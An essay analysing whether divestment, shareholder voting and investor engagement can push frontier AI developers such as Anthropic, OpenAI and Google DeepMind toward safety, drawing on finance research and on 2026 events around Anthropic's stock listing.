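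Staff at these companies have already heard the moral case against their work. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down", as quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Marks stays because he hopes his safety research will reduce the danger. To persuade someone like him to leave, a campaign would have to show that his work doesn't help, which a university can't do by selling its shares.

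If a divestment campaign did persuade people to leave, its effect would depend on who left. Coxon had spent three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so the industry lost a capabilities researcher when he left. According to Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI over its safety culture, had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major launches. Employees with moral doubts are the most likely to respond to stigma, and they may also be the ones arguing for delay in meetings. A developer that lost them could carry on with a less cautious staff. Both resignations show that conscience can make people leave. Neither man said that a divestment campaign had influenced him, so the resignations don't show that selling shares would have the same effect.

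### Would a squeezed developer cut safety work first?

Some critics of divestment argue that it makes bad companies worse. Hartzmark and Shue's *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022) measured how companies' greenhouse gas emissions respond to changes in their cost of capital. The fifth of companies with the highest emissions produced about 260 times as much per dollar of revenue as the fifth with the lowest. The high emitters became dirtier when capital became more expensive and cleaner when it became cheaper. Cheaper capital hardly changed the low emitters, which had little left to cut.

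Their explanation is that cleaner production costs money now and pays off later, so a steelmaker short of cash delays replacing its old furnace. Moving money from steelmakers to insurers would then increase pollution, because insurers emit very little whether their capital is cheap or expensive.

Divestment can backfire in this way only if it makes capital noticeably more expensive. If a boycott adds only a few hundredths of a percentage point to a developer's cost of capital, as Berk and van Binsbergen's model suggests, it can't deprive the company of funds or push it into desperate measures. Critics who argue that divestment has no financial effect therefore can't consistently argue that its financial effect is dangerous.

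Rohleder, Wilkens and Zink (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Effects of Mutual Fund Decarbonization on Stock Prices and Carbon Emissions*. They studied funds that sold shares in high-emitting companies to reduce the emissions of their portfolios. The selling pushed share prices down, and the companies under pressure later cut their emissions more than others did. The results may differ because Hartzmark and Shue looked mainly at financial difficulty in general, which doesn't show managers what investors want changed. When share prices fall because climate-conscious funds are selling, managers have some idea that cutting emissions could bring those investors back.

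Evidence from workplaces supports the worry about safety budgets. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise when US companies carry more debt or their cash flow falls. Training courses and machine guards are easy to postpone because the accident they prevent may be years away. Much AI safety research is easy to postpone for the same reason. Other safety work, such as stopping a model from helping hackers, also protects sales, so a company would be slower to cut it.

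The size of a cut to a developer's resources matters because safety work may use only a small share of them. Anthropic reports that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one sample week. Suppose the company has 100 units of research computing, with 6 for safety and 94 for capabilities. If it loses 5 units, it could take them all from safety and leave capabilities work untouched. If it loses 30, it has to cut capabilities to 70 or fewer, even if it gives up all its safety work. Small cuts are therefore the most likely to do harm without slowing capabilities work, and a boycott can currently produce only small ones.

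The comparison with a steelmaker also fails here. A steelmaker pollutes with equipment it already has, whereas much of the danger from a frontier developer comes from its next, more capable model, which is expensive to train. A severe shortage of money might reduce the developer's safety research, but it might also delay that model.

There is little direct evidence on whether divestment changes AI companies' conduct. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team never received it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), and OpenAI dissolved the team that year. Investors were eager to fund OpenAI at the time, so safety research can go short of resources even when money is plentiful.

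Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggests that a strong position helps a developer act cautiously. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the company delayed the model for several months when its leaders felt they were "leading the pack". His remark is about competition more than cash, but a company that runs short of money is likely to fall behind. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School sees a danger in success too, because shareholders may push back against safety decisions that lower the share price. On balance, a developer in financial trouble would probably cut some safety work early, but nobody has yet seen a leading developer lose its funding.

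### Rewarding the best developer and threatening the rest

If a falling share price has more effect when investors say what they want changed, an investor might do better to reward improvement than to exclude a whole industry. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) argues that excluding every company in a harmful industry gives none of them a reason to improve, because a company that improves is still excluded. An investor who holds shares in the companies that take some corrective action, a policy the paper calls tilting, gives managers a reason to take it.

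Tilting can increase harm, because a higher share price lets a company raise money more cheaply and expand. It reduces harm only if the effect of the corrective action outweighs the growth. For example, if the action cuts the harm from each unit of output by 10% and the reward makes the company 2% larger, total harm falls to 91.8% of its previous level (1.02 × 0.90). If the action cuts harm per unit by only 1%, total harm rises to about 101%, and exclusion would have been better.

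Competition between developers makes this harder in AI. Suppose the developer in the first example accounted for a third of the total danger. Its improvement would lower the total by about 2.7%. If its growth made rivals hurry, and this raised their contribution by just over 4%, the increase would cancel that reduction. So an investor who wants to reward the safest developer needs to know how its rivals will react as well as how safe it is.

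The investor would also need a corrective action that outsiders can verify, but AI safety has no agreed measure comparable to tonnes of carbon. Amodei can point to the delay of Mythos, while Calvin's list included spending on AI that speeds up AI research and a change to Anthropic's safety policy. An investor could rank Anthropic first or well down, depending on which of these points seemed more important.

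Executives have reason to care about the reward. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, so a 1% rise in the price is worth over $200 million to each of them. In the boycott model, investors with 2% of the market change the price by only 0.05% to 0.4%, but even that would be worth $10 million to $80 million per founder. Such a sum may not change a decision that a founder believes affects human survival, but it is enough to make tilting worth considering for a large group of investors with a clear standard.

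A conditional threat applies the same incentive to a single company. A large fund manager could tell Alphabet that it will sell unless Google DeepMind moves a stated part of its research budget from capabilities to safety. Alphabet could agree, because DeepMind is only one part of its business and the change would disrupt it much less than losing a major shareholder. The investor has to set terms that outsiders can check and drop the threat when the company meets them. Governments that impose economic sanctions often do neither, which leaves the target no reason to give way.

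A fund that carries out its threat to sell loses its influence over the company, so the company may suspect a bluff. The threat would be more believable if the fund adopted a rule in advance that required it to sell if a deadline passed. Even if the threat worked, researchers could lose their jobs and do the same work for a rival. Moving them to safety research would avoid that.

### The MisAnthropic statement

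The statement against Anthropic that appeared on the eve of its listing was the most prominent attempt so far to stigmatise a frontier developer. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, names the Center for AI Safety as the organiser, but according to the Center's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it "joined" a coalition of signatories. The Center clearly did more than sign, since the addresses given for enquiries are its own and its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke for the campaign.

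At least 80 people with very different views had signed by the time of the listing. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, Bill McKibben, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Exame (2026) noted that having a rival company's founder on the list raises questions about signatories' interests.

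They complained that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first", while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also accused it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. Its lobbying record is mixed. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to a California safety bill and said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but never formally endorsed it. In 2025 it supported the state's transparency law.

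*The MisAnthropic Statement* ends by urging people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, without saying how. It doesn't ask investors to refuse the shares or the company to make any particular change. A more specific demand would probably have drawn fewer signatures, since Soares and Verdon could hardly agree on one. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed it, more directly urged people considering the offering to think twice before they risked "the lives of their loved ones", The National reported.

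Targeting Anthropic conflicts with the idea of rewarding the best developer. The campaigner Holly Elmore, another signatory, argues in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic does the same harm as its competitors and adds to it by persuading people that superintelligence is safe in its hands. If she is right, praising the most careful company helps the whole industry recruit and raise money. But a developer that sees its most safety-conscious rival receive the harshest criticism might conclude that it would gain nothing by being more cautious.

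Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. In remarks NPR reported from listing day, Amodei promised not to bend to business or political pressure. This addressed the general worry about public companies but not the signatories' charges.

The offering went ahead as planned. Orders exceeded $500 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. The campaigners' statement came out on 18 November, the day the company set its price, which was good timing for publicity but very late for changing investors' minds. By then the offering had attracted several times the orders it needed, and Anthropic had already increased the size of the sale and its price, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reported.

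Divestment campaigners also can't take much credit for the fall in Anthropic's shares below the offer price on 24 November. Technology stocks had been falling for weeks, and some investors blamed the way the banks had distributed the shares. Facebook fell below its offer price on its second day of trading in 2012 without any comparable campaign, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* pointed out.

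So the case is good evidence that a last-minute open letter won't stop a popular offering, but nobody had much reason to think it would. The letter's effect on recruitment or legislation could take years to appear. Outsiders might detect it if the share of researchers accepting Anthropic's job offers fell relative to OpenAI's, or if legislators cited the letter when they voted. According to Exame, Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but declined to sign for fear of damaging relationships or funding. If so, criticising Anthropic was still riskier for some of them than staying quiet, the opposite of what a successful stigma would produce.

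### The protests and their different complaint

Many protesters against the listing were worried about losing money. Stop Funding Billionaires, a coalition of unions, student groups and community organisations, demonstrated outside Anthropic's offices in New York and San Francisco on 9 and 10 November and demanded that the company cancel the offering. The coalition's organisers said that index funds would soon put an expensive, speculative stock into workers' retirement savings, Infobae reported. Police arrested five protesters in New York.

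The coalition returned on listing day, when police arrested at least four people who had tried to block the door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square. Some protesters also objected to Anthropic's military and surveillance work, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*. Common Dreams' *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'* quotes one of those arrested, who called for a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout when the bubble bursts.

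The protests in San Francisco that day were about safety. Former OpenAI and Anthropic researchers spoke at a rally against recursive self-improvement, and members of a second group, Stop AI, sat in front of Anthropic's entrance until police removed four of them. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reported that protesters at both events wanted Congress to regulate the industry. Coxon, who attended, told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026).

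The financial complaint gives Anthropic no reason to become safer. Savers who object because the stock is overpriced want a lower price, and they would still object if the company doubled its safety research. Safety campaigners fear that the company will succeed in building something dangerous, so a crash that wiped out its orders might relieve them while causing savers heavy losses. The two groups can still support the same politicians. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren raised both concerns the day before the listing, when she asked the US markets regulator to protect investors and Congress to put safeguards on advanced AI. Rules on what index funds may buy would address only her first request.

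## Can shareholders make a developer safer by staying?

A shareholder who sells gives up their vote, so the case for staying depends largely on what that vote can achieve. The best-known formal argument for staying is *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022), whose co-author Oliver Hart later signed the statement against Anthropic. The paper compares voting to change a harmful company with selling its shares or boycotting its products. Voting works much better in the model, provided that most shareholders care at least slightly about other people and that shareholders get to decide the question, which they don't at most frontier developers.

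### Why a small shareholder would vote for less harm

In the model, a company can stay "dirty" and cause the world harm worth *h*, or pay a cost *δ* (delta) to become "clean". Cleaning up is worth doing if *h* is greater than *δ*. Each shareholder gives other people's gains and losses a weight *λ* (lambda) between 0 and 1. At 0 they are purely selfish, and at 1 they care about a stranger's dollar as much as their own.

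Suppose a shareholder owns a fraction *s* of the company. Cleaning up costs them *sδ*. Everyone else gains *h*, minus what the other shareholders lose. The shareholder votes to clean up if:

**λ × [h − (1 − s)δ] > sδ**

Someone who owns a tiny piece of every company has an *s* close to zero, so they personally lose almost nothing from a cleanup. They vote to clean up whenever *h* is greater than *δ*, even if *λ* is very small. A large shareholder has more to lose and would have to be more altruistic to vote the same way.

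The paper's example is DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic chemical, PFOA, for about $19 million instead of releasing it into the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of damage. Burning it would have cost the Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of DuPont, $3.8 million, so they would have preferred to pollute unless their *λ* was above about 1%. It would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across the US stock market 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and her coauthors have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

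Voting also solves the free-rider problem. If a majority votes to clean up, every shareholder pays, including those who voted against it.

To apply the same calculation to AI, suppose a developer could delay its next model by six months, which would cost its shareholders $50 billion and reduce the expected harm to everyone by $200 billion. The investor with $500,000 in the whole market would lose about $500 and should vote for the delay if they are even slightly altruistic. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 1.8% of the company and would lose $900 million. But a founder would still favour the delay with a *λ* of only 0.6%, and the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. So if they refused such a delay, it would more likely be because they didn't believe it would prevent $200 billion of harm than because they were greedy.

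That belief is a problem for the model, which assumes that everyone knows *h* and *δ* and that one company's harm doesn't depend on what its rivals do. In a race it does, and if customers and researchers moved to a less careful developer during the delay, *h* could be small or even negative. Two shareholders who care equally about humanity could then vote in opposite ways.

### Why selling achieves less in the model

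In the *Exit vs. Voice* model, managers clean up their companies if that raises the share price. But other investors buy some of the shares that objectors sell, as in Berk and van Binsbergen's model, and this limits the pressure on managers. If 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies become clean, according to a summary of an earlier version of the paper (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020).

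Sellers also personally give up some return and diversification. In the model, nobody sells unless the most altruistic investors are willing to pay most of the clean-up cost by themselves. If nobody's *λ* is above a quarter and the harm is less than twice the cost of preventing it, nobody sells.

This part of the argument is weaker for a technology that might kill everyone. Someone who fears that will think *h* is many times larger than *δ*, and the model then allows for some selling. The paper also concedes that exit campaigns are better than votes at changing people's minds, because each famous seller makes news. If most shareholders are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling is more effective.

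Investors who sell also have a commitment problem. Once their boycott has persuaded some companies to clean up, these investors can make more money by buying back shares in the companies that haven't. Managers who expect this have less reason to clean up. An institution can make its boycott more credible by adopting a public rule against owning the shares, especially if it also publishes its holdings.

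### Who controls the votes?

In their model, Broccardo and colleagues assume that shareholders have a binding vote and that nobody controls the result. They acknowledge that voice is infeasible when one person holds most of the votes, and name Mark Zuckerberg as an example.

| Company | Who controls the votes | What outside shareholders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose shares carry ten votes each | Vote, but lose if both founders oppose them; one class of share has no vote |
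| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, in the same way | Vote, but lose if he opposes them |
| Microsoft | Nobody; each share has one vote | Win a vote if enough large funds agree |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Vote, but lose if he opposes them |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | Negotiate privately; the company is unlisted |
| Anthropic | Seven founders on general matters; a trust for most board seats | Vote, but lose to the founders |

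Only Microsoft resembles the company in the model, and it is more a backer of frontier developers than a leading developer itself. Its shareholders could press it to use its commercial relationship to influence OpenAI, but the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors. The Anthropic shares held by Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon generally carry no votes, so a successful campaign at any of the three would give campaigners almost no votes at Anthropic.

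Large investors did try to stop SpaceX from adopting such a structure. On 14 May 2026, before the company's listing, the heads of three public pension systems that together manage more than $1 trillion wrote to its executives. They were the New York City and New York State comptrollers and the chief executive of CalPERS, which invests for California's public employees. They were responding to press reports about a confidential draft prospectus, which described permanent extra votes for Musk and a rule that would let him veto his own dismissal. Shareholders with complaints would also have to use private arbitration instead of the courts.

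The pension systems asked SpaceX for one vote per share, or an expiry date for the extra votes. They also wanted a mostly independent board, separate people as chair and chief executive, no compulsory arbitration, and independent review of deals between Musk's companies, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost Raise Alarm* (2026). The announcement of the letter included no threat to boycott the offering. SpaceX listed in June, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, later said the listing had concentrated power with Musk. The investors wanted to protect their money and made no demand about AI safety, but the episode still shows that even a trillion dollars gives investors little influence when plenty of others want to buy.

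### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of its general votes through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder has one vote in the LLC and the majority decides, so four people can direct the whole block. According to the Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*, each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through their own shares, which brings the founders' total to about 61%. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that their control extends to shareholder proposals and to the board seats that the Trust doesn't fill.

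Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and designed it to have five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees choose their own successors. They hold a special class of stock that gives them only one important power, which is to elect and remove some of the directors. This power grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised money.

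The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it, according to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. At the listing, the Trust elected four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust's power works through the directors, so the trustees would have to find or appoint directors willing to dismiss him.

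Shareholders can change this arrangement, but outside shareholders can't do so alone. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. thezvi reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. If that is right, the Trust could restrain one reckless founder, but it would struggle to restrain founders and employees who agreed to go faster.

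The prospectus also describes what happens once most of the founders have left. Their special share disappears, and the board splits into three groups, with one group up for election each year. This would slow down an investor who wanted to replace the board. Outside shareholders would have more say than they have now, but the Trust would still choose most of the directors.

The trustees may not see slowing AI down as their job. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, comes from global health, and another trustee, Ben Bernanke, is a former head of the US central bank. The Trust looks to thezvi like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In an essay, itbb notes that Anthropic's revised safety policy lets the Trust demand outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but argues that this covers existing models and gives the Trust no authority over the next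 training run. That is true of the Trust's direct powers, but a board majority prepared to replace the chief executive could still greatly influence what he trained.

### OpenAI's board in 2017 and 2023

OpenAI's history gives some idea of whether a board with such powers could use them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned about AI risk, committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant gave Open Philanthropy a more direct say in how OpenAI was run than shares usually give an investor. At OpenAI's reported value in November 2026, $30 million would buy about 0.002% of the company.

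Karnofsky left the board in 2021. It is hard to say what his seat achieved, because board discussions are private. The grant also gave OpenAI money and the approval of a funder known for its caution, so someone who thinks OpenAI later made the race worse could fairly count that against the grant.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Other investors, including the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed for his return. Thrive was also preparing to buy shares from employees, who stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI collapsed. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors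 who had removed him left the board.

So investors without votes can have strong influence, and they may use it against the people whose job is to restrain the company. Staff probably mattered more than investors in this case, although the investors gave them somewhere else to work. Anthropic's trustees could face the same alliance of staff and investors if they tried to remove a popular chief executive, and Anthropic's employees now own far more valuable shares than OpenAI's did in 2023. OpenAI's directors also explained their decision badly. A board that published a specific safety reason might keep more of its staff.

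### What can shareholder proposals do?

Shareholders of a listed US company can put proposals to its annual meeting, but the vote is usually advisory. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2021) notes that management can also keep a proposal off the ballot if it concerns "ordinary business operations". A company could easily argue that the date of its next training run is ordinary business. A request for a report on AI risks is more likely to reach the ballot, so campaigners tend to ask for disclosure.

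In 2024, shareholder proposals for more disclosure about AI failed but won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 36% at Microsoft. The 2026 season was harder for campaigners because staff at the US markets regulator had stopped reviewing most company requests to exclude proposals, which left companies freer to leave them out.

At Alphabet and Meta, no proposal could pass in 2025 or 2026 without votes from the founders. A low total at such a company can hide a lot of discontent among outside shareholders. If insiders hold 55% of the votes and oppose a proposal that wins 20%, about 44% of the outside votes supported it. Managers may notice that level of support, but they don't have to act on it.

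Broader evidence partly supports both sides. Broccardo and colleagues report that the share of environmental and social proposals winning a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021. Support has fallen sharply since then. They also cite research finding that companies reduced their toxic emissions after environmental investors targeted them with proposals. I expect a weaker effect in AI, because a developer's caution is harder to measure than a factory's emissions.

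For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle legal claims on the subject, The Straits Times reported. The shareholders had identified a real financial risk, but it took legal claims to make Meta pay.

Organising a campaign is rarely worthwhile for a small investor, but *Exit versus Voice* suggests that a fund could do it and charge investors a fee. If each proposal costs *c*, and passing it would change the company's conduct, an investor should join when their *λ* is above *c*/(*h* − *δ*). A $1 million campaign for the imagined six-month delay would be worth joining for anyone with a *λ* above about seven millionths. At Anthropic or Meta, though, a fund could spend the $1 million and lose to the founders.

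### Do shareholders want caution?

Giving shareholders more power would make developers safer only if shareholders wanted safety. Share prices fell after Amodei called for a slowdown, which suggests that many investors expected caution to cost them money. He published his essay on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk agreed with it over the weekend. On Monday, shares in SoftBank, which owned about 13% of OpenAI, fell by as much as 13%. South Korea's main index fell 2.4% and Japan's fell 1.1%. Futures pointed to a 1.2% fall in the Nasdaq 100 at the US open, according to Financial Times figures relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

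Shares in memory chip makers fell particularly sharply, with Kioxia losing more than 6% and SK Hynix 4.3%. Their shareholders would lose money if developers bought fewer chips, regardless of how the slowdown affected everyone else. Shares in the Chinese developer Z.AI fell 7.4%, but the company had also just announced that it would issue more shares and debt.

A price can fall because a policy will reduce profits, even if most shareholders approve of the policy, so the falls don't show how these investors would vote. But they show that slowing a whole industry costs savers more than slowing one company. A 1.2% fall costs someone with $500,000 in a Nasdaq 100 fund $6,000, compared with $500 for the investor in the earlier example. The benefits of an industry-wide slowdown would be larger too, but a person close to retirement might still vote against it. *Exit versus Voice* acknowledges that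 its result weakens if people mind each further loss more than the last.

Anthropic's own listing is evidence to the contrary. The company warned in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public mission, and on listing day Amodei promised to take as long as safety required. The shares still closed 17% above the offer price, on a day when US indexes touched seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers evidently tolerated the promise, though they may have doubted that Anthropic would keep it, since the company has said it will not slow down alone.

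Investors may reward only the kinds of caution they can see. As itbb points out, Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, soon after it dropped its commitment to pause and during a costly public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, with no visible effect on investors. Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that we can't infer much from its valuation about how investors judged any of these decisions. But customers could see the company refuse the Pentagon, while hardly anyone outside could see how it decided when to train a model. Shareholders who want caution could start by asking developers to publish those decisions.

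According to Mint, Altman said at OpenAI's 2026 developer conference that the company would not go public until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models, because investors' expectations might otherwise take priority. The journalist Kevin Roose similarly argued, on a podcast quoted by Futurism, that all the developers would find it harder to slow down once large investors, index funds and retirees owned their shares.

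Altman's explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had stopped taking investors' money. It was seeking at least $30 billion privately at the time, and private investors also expect a return. However, they can't sell as easily as shareholders on an exchange, so employees don't have a falling share price to watch every day after a bad quarter. Altman may also have had commercial reasons to wait, but delaying a listing is costly for a company that needs so much money, which makes his stated reason more believable.

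The cost of a pause depends partly on what a developer has already promised to pay. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised more than $100 billion from new shares in November. Together, these sums would cover the year's commitments more than three times over, and its existing models would still earn revenue during a pause. Shareholders could therefore tolerate a pause in training for at least the next year without risking the company's survival.

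### Private pressure and patient owners

The best reply to doubts about shareholders' influence is that much of it would be out of public view. A fund manager who persuades Alphabet to delay a model has good reason to keep quiet, since executives are more likely to give way if they don't have to admit it. Broccardo and colleagues cite several studies of other industries in which private engagement by socially responsible funds worked. The lack of public victories in AI is therefore only weak evidence that engagement fails.

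The same secrecy makes it easy for investors to claim influence they don't have. A fund could deposit its request with an outside auditor before the meeting, then publish it a year later along with what the company did. Without some record like this, clients can't tell whether the fund is trying to influence the company or just holding its shares.

Patient shareholders could also protect a pause that managers had already chosen. Suppose Microsoft stopped training its largest models and its shares fell by a fifth. A hostile investor would need other shareholders' votes to replace the directors. Those who thought the pause worthwhile could refuse, even if they had never asked for it. Backing a pause takes less expertise than deciding when a company should pause, because the managers have already looked at the evidence and accepted the cost.

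Even if shareholders secure a pause, a takeover could end it. If the pause lowers a company's value from $100 billion to $80 billion, a bidder who plans to end it can offer $90 billion. Each small shareholder has reason to accept, even if most of them would have voted to keep the pause, because one refusal almost certainly won't stop the sale. Legal defences now make hostile takeovers of US companies difficult. At Anthropic, the founders' special share is a further barrier, according to the prospectus as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The share would prevent outsiders from ending a pause as well as from forcing one.

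None of this requires a large holding. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, a shareholder could file a proposal after owning $2,000 of shares for three years, or $25,000 for one. Pension funds and large asset managers can hope for a meeting with executives, but an individual who buys $100,000 of Anthropic shares gets hardly any more influence than one who buys $2,000.

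## Does a developer that does safety research make AI safer or speed up the race?

Even an investor with little power over a developer needs to judge whether the developer does more good than harm, since that determines whether a small contribution to its success is desirable. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic because it has argued its case in the most detail. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could make much the same case.

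### The case for building at the frontier

Anthropic makes several separate claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

One argument that such developers make AI safer is that useful safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers to fit written principles. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, says that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. It lists a shortage of computing power and a failed training run among the risks to that work.

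Anthropic also expects good practice to spread. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company would need before training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would try to match or beat its safeguards.

Anthropic also hoped to influence policy. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic planned to show governments and other companies the evidence and ask them to act. *Core views* argues that only people who work with large models can produce such evidence.

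Finally, Anthropic warns in its current policy that if it stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

The company has admitted from early on that this strategy has a downside. *Core views* calls it a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety reasons might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

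### The case against

Critics reply that a strong new competitor makes everyone else hurry. If OpenAI is losing customers to Anthropic, it has to release models sooner and spend more on them, even if Anthropic has good motives for winning those customers.

Critics say that a reputation for safety draws talent and money into capabilities work. A researcher who would never join an ordinary AI company might join a careful one, then spend years helping it train larger models. The MisAnthropic statement makes this complaint.

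Competition may also lead a company to break its promises to be careful. A company can do safety research at the frontier only while it stays there. If keeping a promise would make the company fall behind, the reason it gives for existing is also a reason to break the promise.

Some critics think a developer would do more for safety by stopping than by continuing. If a company worth more than a trillion dollars closed because it couldn't make its product safe, governments would struggle to ignore it. The company could also stop training new models and spend its remaining money on safety research, using the models it already has and asking rivals for access to theirs. One objection is that the public would mistake a shutdown for a business failure, but that is less plausible when investors are keen to own the company's shares.

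### Does safety research need a frontier company?

Other developers use some of the safety research these companies produce. In May 2025 Anthropic began using classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that some other companies have built similar classifiers. It doesn't name them, and they might have had the idea independently because they faced the same danger.

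Researchers need capable models to study some dangers, but they don't necessarily need to work for the company that builds them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, describes how little access most outsiders get. Anthropic offers them free credit, usually $1,000, to use its ordinary models, and reserves deeper access for very few testing partners. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. By contrast, the Chinese developer DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and publishes copies from partway through training, which help researchers see how a model's behaviour develops. DeepSeek's models are usually weaker than the best closed ones.

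Safety researchers need to work at frontier developers partly because those developers restrict outside access to their models. If developers gave independent researchers the same access as their own staff, a safety-minded person could study the best models without helping to build them. Anthropic argues that a developer also has to put the findings into products quickly, which outsiders can't do. That is a good reason for every developer to employ safety researchers, but a weaker reason to found another developer.

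Safety research can also speed up the race directly. The standard method of steering models with human ratings came partly from safety researchers and made chatbots far more useful. *Core views* acknowledges a long dispute about whether this was "really" safety research and says that it was, but the same work can also advance capabilities. *Core views* also says that members of the team that later founded Anthropic showed in 2019 how predictably models improve with more computing power, and that the team then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Their results gave the whole industry a reason to build bigger models.

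Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race accelerated anyway. This supports Anthropic's claim that other developers will go ahead without it. It also shows that the company could once study a strong model without selling it.

Some early investors and outside writers believed, after talking with Amodei, that Anthropic would release only models weaker than its rivals' best. Employees have since said that Anthropic never explicitly committed to this. The company ended its earlier restraint in March 2024 when it released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as an advance on the frontier.

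### The pledge to pause

Rivals adopted policies like Anthropic's. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar ones within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted them. But governments also encouraged these policies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to write them, so some of these companies might have written one even if Anthropic hadn't.

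The original policy set capability thresholds, such as a model being able to help a person with modest skills make a biological weapon. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If it couldn't provide them in time, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had an escape clause. In the policy's first version, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

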